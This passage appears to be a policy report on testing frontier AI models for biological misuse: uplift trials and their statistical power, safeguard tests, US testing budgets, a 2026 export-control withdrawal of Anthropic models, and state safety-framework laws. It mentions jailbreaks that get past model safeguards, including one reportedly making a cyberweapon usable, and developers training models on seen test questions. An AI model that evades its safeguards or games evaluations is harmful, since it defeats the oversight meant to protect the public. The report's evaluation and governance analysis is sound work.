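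The trial was too small to settle the question, because so few people in either group finished the core tasks. Its planners had expected success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the low rates observed, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately, so even the nine who finished had not shown they could run a whole project.

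A pass mark has to account for uncertainty in trial results. On the core tasks, the success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A law that blocked a model only when a trial had proved uplift would have let these models pass, but a law that cleared a model only when a trial had ruled out a doubling of the success rate would have blocked them, because the confidence interval extends above 2. The choice between these rules determines whether the developer or the public bears the risk of an inconclusive test.

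### Tests of safeguards

Capability tests measure what a model can do, while safeguard tests measure how much of that capability users can access. SecureBio's BioTIER checks whether a model keeps refusing dangerous biological requests when users reword or disguise them, and whether it still answers harmless ones. A regulator needs both results because a model that refused every biology question would do perfectly on the refusal test but be useless to medical researchers.

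In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to misuse, despite the safeguards models had in 2025. The figure comes from participants' own reports, not an independent count of refusals, and a developer might be content for a model to answer many of the test questions they were given. It still suggests that a regulator should not take a developer's description of its safeguards on trust.

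Unlike a capability test, a safeguard test can also go out of date without any change to the model, because someone may find a new way around a filter the week after the test. Repairs can be slow too. METR estimates that recent filters for chemical and biological dangers probably took teams of engineers months of work, and it recommends that companies build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. A rule that required new safeguards only after a failed test could leave a model on the market without them for months, or keep its developer waiting that long.

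### Why a trial cannot inform a 30-day decision

Suppose that 5% of beginners can complete a dangerous task without help, and a regulator wants to know whether a new model raises this to 10%. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm (the significance level) and aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the power). If p₁ is the success rate without the model, p₂ the rate with it and p̄ their average, the number of people needed in each group is:

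n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.842 from the power. With rates of 0.05 and 0.10, the expression in square brackets is 0.730 + 0.312, or 1.042. Squaring that and dividing by 0.0025 gives about 435 people per group, or 870 in all, which is between five and six times the size of Active Site's trial. In that trial, 16% of participants left early or missed too many sessions. At that rate, a regulator who wanted 870 people to complete the trial would have to recruit about 1,040.

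Small effects require large trials to detect because the sample size formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates. Detecting a rise from 5% to 20% would take only about 76 people per group, roughly what Active Site had. Its trial could therefore have detected a quadrupling of the success rate fairly reliably, but it could easily have missed a doubling, which might matter a great deal for security if many people were trying.

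A trial like Active Site's cannot inform a decision due within 30 days. Its participants spent eight weeks in the laboratory, and METR reports that setting up and running the study took four people more than a year. Companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. More money would not solve this problem, and METR regards skilled staff as scarcer than funds.

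A regulator with 30 days can run benchmarks, agent tasks and safeguard tests, and bring in some expert red-teamers. SecureBio had access to a model from 2 to 9 April 2026, before its release, with the developer's biological filters off. The model beat every expert score on the question-based tests. Its results on longer tasks, including one that used biological design software, were also strong but less conclusive. In that week, SecureBio could establish that the model was very capable, but could not determine what it would let a beginner do in a laboratory.

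METR proposes running large trials about every six months, alongside the quick tests run on each new model. The trials would show what benchmark scores have meant in practice, so that a regulator could interpret the next model's scores with some confidence. This seems the most workable arrangement available, but METR points out that it assumes a release can be reversed, at least in part. If a trial finds a problem with a hosted model, the developer can tighten its safeguards. With an open-weight model, the evidence would arrive after people had downloaded the weights. A regulator would need either a stricter pass mark for such models or the power to delay their release.

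### Do high scores mean real danger?

People who doubt the danger argue that if models make beginners four times as accurate in trials at a computer but no more successful in laboratory trials, hands-on skill must be holding them back. Specialists call this tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people find hard to write down and mostly learn by doing. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know what to ask a model or recognise when its answer is wrong, and that skills such as keeping samples sterile may be easier to learn from a demonstration. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and those with access to AI models became less convinced over the eight weeks that the models were helping.

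The result surprised most of the specialists who had made predictions, and according to METR several of them lowered their estimates of the current risk. That is a reasonable response to a well-designed trial, but the trial is evidence only about the models of mid-2025, and a later study has complicated the explanation for the result.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by researchers from SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. It looked at the task of assembling DNA, which begins with choosing the right pieces and the right method. A good model should help with that step, because it only requires analysis. The original study had counted 56 people in the group with models as requesting the correct materials, but only 12 of them finished the task, which made practical skill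 look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that many had ordered wrong pieces along with the right ones, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had tried something that could have worked.

Of the 29 participants who chose correctly, 12 succeeded (41%), compared with 21% of all 56. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore attribute part of the low success rate to bad advice from the models, and they report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. They acknowledge that the 41% is an upper estimate, because the people who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. Those who chose correctly may also have been more able. Even so, the reanalysis weakens the most reassuring interpretation of the trial, because better models can correct bad advice but may not make up for a lack of manual skill.

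Another SecureBio team (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the skill barrier was never very high. They distinguish routine techniques, which they think a person can learn in days with supervision or weeks without, from diagnosing an unfamiliar failure, which takes years to learn. They argue that the simplest misuse would need only foundational skills, and that large numbers of students already have these. Active Site's results partly support them. Cell culture was supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the beginners without AI models managed it. But very few people in either group completed all the core tasks, so being able to learn each technique did not mean being able to combine them.

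If beginners can learn the basic skills from videos, the danger is greater than many people assume, but less of it comes from AI. Rules on who can buy synthetic DNA or use a laboratory would then do more good than rules on chatbots. The case for regulating models is strongest where beginners lack expert judgment, such as working out why an experiment failed, because they can't easily get it elsewhere and models can increasingly supply it. OpenAI has also used a model to improve a standard, harmless laboratory method for joining pieces of DNA.

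Automation may lower the skill barrier further. Scientists in Shanghai have built AutoDNA, a laboratory where AI agents turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments and coordinate the equipment that carries them out. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, notes that people still built and configured it, prepared its chemicals and dealt with some equipment failures. The experiments did not involve living cells, and the work does not show that a beginner could use such a laboratory to do anything dangerous. But automation may make tests of what people can do by hand a poorer guide to what they can accomplish.

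A measured uplift does not translate directly into a level of risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that forecasters would associate a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is an informed guess, but regulators have little else to go on, since nobody can run an experiment on how often terrorists succeed. Learning the trial's results and one another's forecasts brought the forecasters' estimates closer together, which suggests that more trials would narrow the disagreement.

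Nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial with experts, who have less to learn and may be closer to doing serious harm. METR expects such trials to be much harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define when the work is new, and the research needs closer supervision. For now, high benchmark scores justify requiring safeguards and further testing, especially since it is easier to relax safeguards later than to undo a release. They are not a strong reason to ban a model outright.

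### What CAISI and NIST have published

NIST has issued two draft documents that bear directly on these tests. The older, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), covers how developers should assess and manage the risk that people will misuse their models, with an appendix on chemical and biological risks. Its second public draft came out in January 2025. The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 would have given the guidance some legal force, but President Trump rescinded the order that same month.

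CAISI's newer draft, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmark tests of language models. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI wanted to make such tests more valid, transparent and reproducible, and took public comments until 31 March 2026. The draft is for "voluntary adoption". It would help with one of the problems above, that small differences in how testers run a benchmark can make two scores impossible to compare.

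AI 800-2 does not cover trials with people, but researchers have started to propose standards for them. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about randomised controlled trials (RCTs) for *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, and describe shared libraries of tasks and fixed, numbered versions of the testing software as emerging solutions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines, drawing on fields with a longer history of trials, such as medicine and economics. A regulator could start from either paper, but neither can determine what result should count as a pass.

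CAISI also runs its own tests. A March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026) lists assessments of models' cyber, chemical and biological capabilities among CAISI's work. Its published evaluations this year include those of two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to NIST. CAISI could test them without the developers' permission but could not delay their release.

No U.S. federal law requires developers to follow either draft or to run any particular biological test before releasing a model. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but it is hard to compare results between companies. The British government tests models by agreement with their developers. In the United States, some companies voluntarily give outside testers access. According to SecureBio, the companies often decide what those testers may examine, and nothing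 requires them to act on the findings.

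## Who pays for testing

A law can require an agency to test frontier models without funding the tests. Public money passes through several steps before it reaches the testers, and a testing programme can stall at any of them.

### How a US agency gets its money

The first step is a law that creates the task or permits the spending. A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year for it from fiscal year 2027, which starts on 1 October 2026, to fiscal year 2032. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody could yet say how much CAISI needed. He also withdrew an amendment that would have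 removed a cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. Even if the bill became law, CAISI would not receive the authorised money until Congress appropriated it.

Agencies prepare the president's budget request long before the money is due, so it may not cover duties that arise in the meantime. In June 2026, Congress was still working on the 2027 budget and NIST had already begun planning for 2028 (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). Congress does not have to follow the request. For 2026, the administration asked for about $707 million for NIST's main research account (NIST, 2025). Congress provided about $844 million for the laboratories, plus $405 million for projects its members chose.

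Congress then appropriates the money. For fiscal year 2026, it gave "no less than" $55 million to NIST's work on AI, of which "up to" $10 million was for CAISI, Federal Budget IQ reports. Because the $10 million was a maximum, NIST could have given CAISI less without defying Congress. Congressional negotiators settled the text in January 2026, three months after the fiscal year began.

The 2027 budget is also late. On 19 November, Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reported that Congress was still negotiating it and that temporary funding would run out on 11 December. Temporary funding generally keeps agencies at the previous year's level and prevents new programmes, so a planned expansion has to wait.

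Finally, the agency has to spend what it receives. In 2025 NIST had $51.0 million for AI but committed only $38.2 million, and had 81 posts but the equivalent of 67 full-time staff, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. Sometimes the delay comes from above the agency. The Stand Up for Science Foundation, which campaigns for research funding, describes growing concern in Congress that agencies are delaying, redirecting or failing to spend money.

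Classified biological tests also need staff with security clearance and secure rooms. The 2027 request for CAISI's expansion includes $1.8 million for equipment but nothing for land or buildings. The projects that Gates and Szakal list for NIST's separate construction budget are mostly repairs, such as to roofs and lifts. CAISI would probably have to borrow secure space from another part of government, such as the Department of Energy.

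### CAISI's budget and staff

The Commerce Department set up CAISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and in March 2024 Congress allotted it up to $10 million. The ceiling was the same two years later, although AI models had become far more capable. The administration now wants to raise CAISI's budget to $27 million.

| Fiscal year | CAISI | All of NIST's AI work | Posts in all of NIST's AI work |
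|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Not listed separately | $51.0 million | 81 |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | $56.0 million | 93 |
| 2027 (requested) | $27 million | $73.0 million | 127 |

NIST gives CAISI's current budget as $11 million, not $10 million. Gates and Szakal put the 2027 total at $28 million, but they seem to have counted an inflation adjustment for NIST's whole AI programme as part of CAISI's increase. The House Science Committee's hearing briefing, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), also gives the total as $27 million.

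Of the $16 million increase, $11 million would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models for capabilities, vulnerabilities and national security threats. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". The request lists chemical and biological threats among the growing demands on CAISI but sets aside no sum for them.

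The increase would also fund 34 new posts. Two are for specialists in offensive cyber operations. None has biology in its title, though some of the five "AI evaluations scientists" might work on it. Salaries for the technical posts are about $144,000 or $169,000, far below what leading AI developers pay. The budget assumes that vacancies will save a quarter of the salary bill in the first year, leaving the equivalent of 25 full-time staff.

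NIST expects CAISI to publish eight rapid evaluation reports in 2027 with the expansion funding and four without it. By 2029, it expects twelve a year with the funding and five without. CAISI may also run tests that it does not publish, but even twelve reports a year would be few given how often developers release new models.

In April 2026, a group of U.S. House members (2026) sought to protect this work by asking the committees that control spending for "full resourcing" of NIST's AI programme. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends funding NIST and CAISI in proportion to their responsibilities. CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

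### What $8 million a year would buy

In September 2025 the Nuclear Threat Initiative called on Congress to give CAISI at least $8 million a year for work on AI and biology. The money would pay for developing safety standards, consulting the people affected and promoting good practice. The figure does not include testing frontier models for biological risk.

NTI also wanted the government and industry to develop technical safeguards for biological AI tools, but from a different source of funding. It proposed reserving 1 to 2% of federal biotechnology investment for biosecurity and biosafety. If Congress spent the $15 billion over five years that the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology had recommended, that share would be $150 million to $300 million.

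The $8 million is still a large sum for CAISI, since Congress allowed the centre up to $10 million for all its work in 2026. If Congress had met NTI's request from that $10 million, CAISI would have had $2 million left for everything else, including its tests of models for cyber and biological threats. The proposal therefore makes sense only as an addition to CAISI's budget.

### NIST's new work on DNA screening

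On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that will require federally funded life scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. Much of the system depends on NIST, which has to write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, verify the screening tools, and test both the tools and the suppliers by trying to get past them. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding".

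Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move to verified screening but doubted that the money would arrive in time. He said that NIST has a lot to do in a very short period and that its funding is uncertain. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on an article in *Science*, includes his remarks and adds that the government gave NIST the job without enough money to do it.

NIST's budget documents partly support Endy's doubt. The 2027 request, sent to Congress in April, seven months before the policy came out, would cut NIST's biotechnology programme from $57.4 million to $38 million. It would keep all 150 posts, leaving much less for contracts and equipment. NIST says it would use the remaining money primarily to help companies develop and manufacture products such as medicines. If the programme also has to fund the screening work, the two will compete for a smaller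 budget. Congress could reject the cut, and the Stand Up for Science Foundation reports that the Senate's bills keep most civilian research budgets close to their 2026 levels.

A shortage of money at NIST would also affect researchers. They are allowed to buy DNA only from certified suppliers, and to be certified, a supplier must use a screening tool that NIST has verified. If NIST is late in verifying tools, the government will have to postpone the rule, accept tools that nobody has checked properly, or leave researchers with too few places to buy DNA.

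### The UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office

The British institute has had much more money than CAISI from the start. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million (about $125 million at the time) for the taskforce that became the institute. By 2025 the institute had about £66 million a year.

The EU AI Office is harder to compare because it is a department of the European Commission with many other jobs, including promoting European AI. In 2025 it had more than 125 staff, only some of whom worked on the safety of the most capable models. That year the Commission also offered outside contracts worth about €9 million for technical help with AI safety, including work on chemical and biological risks.

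| Body | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Up to $10 million (fiscal year 2026) | Part of a NIST programme with 93 posts (2026) |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $88 million a year (2025) | More than 100 technical staff (2025) |
| EU AI Office | About $10.5 million in outside safety contracts (2025), on top of its running costs | More than 125, across all its work (2025) |

The dollar figures for Britain and the EU use approximate 2025 exchange rates. At those rates, the British institute had almost nine times as much money as CAISI. CAISI's budget is smaller partly because it can call on other US agencies for help with classified work. But even the $27 million the administration wants for CAISI would be less than a third of the British figure.

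A larger budget does not give a testing body more legal power. The British institute can afford more biologists and longer trials than CAISI, but it still depends on developers agreeing to give it access. The EU AI Office has legal power but must divide its staff among many duties.

### Other ways to pay

Congress could make frontier model developers pay for the tests. If the nine companies on SecureBio's dashboard split CAISI's requested $27 million equally, each would pay $3 million a year. That is a small sum for a leading developer but could be hard for a university or start-up to afford, so a law would probably need to exempt them or scale the fee to revenue.

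Federal law normally sends the fees an agency collects to the Treasury, so an agency can keep them only if Congress makes an exception. The draft 2027 spending bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) would let the International Trade Administration keep and use $12 million in fees. NIST's budget request shows no outside income for the account that funds CAISI.

The best-known American model for fees is the Food and Drug Administration, which has charged drug companies for reviewing their products since 1992. The money let it hire more reviewers and decide faster. Critics worry that it also made the agency dependent on the companies it regulates, which negotiate the terms with it every five years. The danger could be greater with frontier AI because so few companies would be paying, and losing one would leave the agency short of money. A compulsory annual fee, fixed in law and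 owed whatever the tests find, would reduce the pressure to please the companies. A fee for each test would be riskier, since the agency would earn more by keeping the companies it tests satisfied.

A developer can hire and pay an outside tester. This requires no public funding, and the tester may already have specialists whom the government would take years to recruit. But the developer chooses the tester, and a tester that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could weaken that incentive by choosing the tester, setting the scope of the tests, and receiving the full results at the same time as the developer.

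The DNA policy already relies on private screening tools that a public body has to verify. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommends expanding the American industry of independent screening firms, but also discusses the risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Private testing still requires public money, because somebody has to check the testers.

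Borrowing staff and computing power can help an agency quickly, especially if, as METR believes, skilled people are harder to find than money. Staff on loan from a developer would know its models well, but they might be reluctant to embarrass an employer they expect to return to. They could reasonably help build testing software, but they should not judge their own company's model or see the secret questions used to test it.

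Borrowed computing power is less of a problem if the agency controls the machines. When a developer runs the tests on its own computers, it may be able to see the testers' questions and train its next model to do well on them. An agency can insist on confidentiality, but it will struggle to check that the developer has complied.

Borrowing staff from other government agencies avoids most of these conflicts. CSIS suggests that CAISI test biological AI models with help from TRAINS, an existing interagency task force that examines AI's national security risks. Its members do not work for the developers, and some have access to classified information. But their agencies can recall them when priorities change, so CAISI could not plan a permanent programme around them.

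Public funding does not guarantee independence either. An administration can direct testing towards its own political aims, as the $5 million for evaluations linked to "American values" suggests, or cut the budget of an agency whose findings it dislikes. It is probably safest to fund permanent staff and secure facilities through appropriations, and each year's model testing through a compulsory fee. Congress would then find it harder to stop the work by omitting a single budget line, and no developer could stop it by refusing to pay.

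## Federal power over a model's release without a new law

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take its two most capable models off the market. Congress had passed no law imposing safety requirements on AI models, and ten days earlier President Trump had signed an order under which government review of new models would be voluntary. The department used export controls, which restrict what American companies may send or disclose to foreigners.

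### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. He had declined to sign an earlier version on 21 May because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. The signed version gives the government at most 30 days with a model, less than some in the industry had expected.

Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), several agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic intelligence, then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.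 The 30 days therefore end at the first limited release, which may come well before the public launch. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues read the review as limited to cybersecurity, and the order's text supports them, since it never mentions biology. Its section on crime directs the Attorney General to prioritise hacking and fraud. A model that was excellent at virology but poor at hacking would fall outside the order. In practice the strongest general-purpose models tend to be good at both, so the NSA might well see a biologically dangerous model, but the order doesn't require anyone to test its biological capabilities.

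The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. The administration reportedly finished it in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework excludes open models. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an unanswered question. The unpublished framework could mention biology, but the order's own threshold depends only on cyber capabilities.

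### The Super Intelligence Force

Biology became part of the administration's plans for frontier models in October, as a topic for study. On 4 October, President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also agreed to commission a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. One of the study's three areas is "biosecurity and dual-use applications" (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026).

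The Super Intelligence Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force does plan a system for AI companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), and its leaders said they would not tolerate late notification. Without a rule requiring these warnings, the government would have to rely on other kinds of pressure to get them. The task force builds on an accord that AI chief executives signed in September, which the president has called "morally binding".

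Former officials differ on how well this approach can work. Vinh Nguyen, once the NSA's chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can work if companies collaborate with the government and others. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and wants clear triggers for action before a crisis. The science advisers could propose such triggers, but someone with legal authority would have to adopt them.

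### How the government withdrew two models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in early June. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using the models, wherever they lived, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). In the letter, the department threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

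The two sides disagreed about what had prompted it. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyberweapon usable. He said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

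On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Three days later a second letter allowed "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5 but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Both models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the first letter.

Meanwhile the government had begun to influence OpenAI's release of its new model, GPT-5.6, too. On 26 June OpenAI limited the model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Conner of the Center for American Progress, who also wrote its analysis, calls the result a de facto licensing system. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had taken much the same view on the day of OpenAI's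 announcement.

An essay in Just Security about the June order predicted that courts would immediately block any permit system without a plausible basis in statute. But OpenAI agreed to a request, so there was no order for a court to block. A developer has good reason to agree to such a request when a competitor has just lost its main products.

### The legal basis

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, by private letter, that it needs a licence for a particular export. These "is informed" letters take effect at once, without the public consultation that usually precedes a regulation. The letter to Anthropic cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including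 China and Russia.

The second power fits the order poorly, since the letter covered foreigners of every nationality and every purpose. It is also unclear whether letting someone use a model counts as an export. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department said that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department could not already control it.

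Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends a prompt never sees the model's weights or code, so it is hard to argue that Anthropic has released the technology to them. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by collecting a huge number of its answers. But an engineer can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from ordinary compiled software, and the rules do not treat showing a foreigner that software in the United States as an export.

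Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He thinks the weights clearly count as technology, and that some dangerous answers might too, if they contain information needed to develop or use a controlled item. But controlling particular answers would not obviously justify banning all foreign use of a model.

### If the concern were biological

Three days before the letter arrived, Anthropic had published a system card describing how it tested the same two models. The company warned in it that the models could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use chemical or biological weapons. According to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, Anthropic judged that the models fell short of its higher threshold, which covers novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". In one exercise, a team of two generalist biologists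 did about 16 hours of work with a model. Graders estimated that the same work could have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

The government still acted over hacking. The table compares its two measures from that month, neither of which set a biological standard.

| Element | Executive Order 14409 | Letter of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Federal agencies; developers may choose to take part | Anthropic |
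| Trigger | A classified threshold for cyber capabilities | A decision by the Commerce Department |
| Test | A classified cyber benchmark | None stated |
| Who verifies | A group of agencies led by the NSA | The Commerce Department |
| Who pays | Agencies, "subject to the availability of appropriations" | No money for testing; Anthropic bore the cost of withdrawal |
| Breach | No penalty | Criminal and civil penalties |

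In a biological case, the Secretary of Commerce could probably decide alone. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the department, told a House committee in July that the action against Anthropic had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. The Secretary could first ask CAISI, also in the department, to test the model, but export law does not require a test or define what result would justify a ban.

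The legal argument might be somewhat stronger than it was in June. "Is informed" letters normally concern activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, and biological weapons are in that category. Export rules already cover certain pathogens and laboratory equipment, which would help an argument based on the model's answers. The government would still have to show that access to the model was an export.

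A developer that objected could apply for a licence, negotiate or sue. Suing would be harder than usual, because the 2018 Act exempts these decisions from the general statute on court review of agency decisions. A challenger would have to argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The customer that sued in June made both arguments, but Anthropic's models were available again eight days later. Negotiation would probably be the only option fast enough for a company losing sales every day.

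Export controls also have a serious gap as a biosecurity measure, because they restrict only foreigners. Americans lost access in June because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. A developer that checked its customers' nationality could obey the same letter and still serve every citizen and permanent resident, including anyone planning an attack inside the country.

A letter could not recall an open-weight model either, so export controls have to work at other points, as *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes. The voluntary framework also excludes open models. The executive's fastest powers are therefore weakest against open models, whose safeguards are the easiest to remove.

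### Other federal levers

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information relevant to national defence. A president could use it to restore a reporting duty like the one in Executive Order 14110, but focused on biology. Section 708 lets companies make voluntary agreements with the government's approval and protects them from antitrust claims. Developers could use such an agreement to agree on common biological tests or share warnings about suspicious customers.

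The Act's other main powers let the government require companies to fill its orders first and finance new production. Congress designed these powers to increase supply, so using them to keep a product off the market would invite a legal challenge. The Act is also temporary. Congress has renewed it more than fifty times, but it lapsed for part of autumn 2025, and the extension passed that December ran only until 30 September 2026.

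An agency could refuse to buy a model until the developer had passed a biological test. This procurement condition would bind only companies that sell to the government, and it would cover only the version they sold unless the contract said otherwise. A developer with enough private customers could avoid the test by not selling to the government, and so could a foreign developer that releases its weights for free.

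The Pentagon tried a harsher method in February 2026, when it designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" during a dispute over a contract for classified systems. A federal judge found that this was probably illegal retaliation for the company's speech, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*. Courts may also be suspicious of a biosecurity condition if it seems to single out a company that has criticised the government.

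Federal research funding can also carry conditions, such as the rules on buying synthetic DNA. These conditions apply to universities, including many that build biological AI models. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues note that such conditions leave companies without federal funding unregulated. Leading frontier developers raise most of their money privately, so a funding condition would give the government little power over them.

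Sanctions law already restricts some cloud services to Russia, so in that respect it may fit hosted models better. But it also protects the exchange of "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify. Harvard Law Review considers sanctions law an even weaker legal basis than export controls.

### Should the executive have this discretion?

Speed is the best reason for leaving the decision to officials. A letter took two models offline in hours, while writing a regulation usually takes months. If a tester found that a hosted model was giving reliable help with a pandemic virus, few people would want the government to hold a public consultation before acting. Secrecy is also useful, because explaining the danger could show others how to exploit it, and developers cannot easily train a model to pass a benchmark they have never seen.

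The Center for American Progress, though critical, says the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and court review. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable. He also wanted protection against political favouritism.

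The June letter offered no such protection. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because it was not based on a formal testing process or agreed threshold and came after customers had started using the models. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. The government may have had a sound security reason, but without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether the order was motivated by safety or by hostility toward Anthropic.

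The lack of a standard also weakens the rule as a safety measure. A developer cannot build safeguards to meet an undisclosed threshold, and a company that fears an arbitrary ban may be slower to report a jailbreak. Urgency can justify acting before all the evidence is in, but it does not explain why the government has still not said, months later, what it was looking for.

These measures are also as easy to reverse as Order 14110 was. The Biden administration wrote a rule adding the weights of advanced models to the export-control list, but in May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. A year later, the department had to rely on a more doubtful legal theory to restrict a model.

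The department could fix part of the problem without Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that it identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control in an existing holding category of the export list, so that every developer knows what would cause concern. The department could do the same for biological capabilities while keeping the exact test questions secret. Developers would have a standard to meet, but a later administration could withdraw it, and it would still be unclear whether remote access is an export.

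## State laws that hold companies to their own safety frameworks

The US government has published no biological standard for frontier models, but the leading developers have written their own safety frameworks. A framework lists the capabilities the developer would consider dangerous, how it will test for them and the safeguards it will apply once a model has them. The developer chooses the threshold and the safeguards, and can change either. California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027.

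### The companies' biological thresholds

The table summarises the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). All three also cover chemical weapons.

| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
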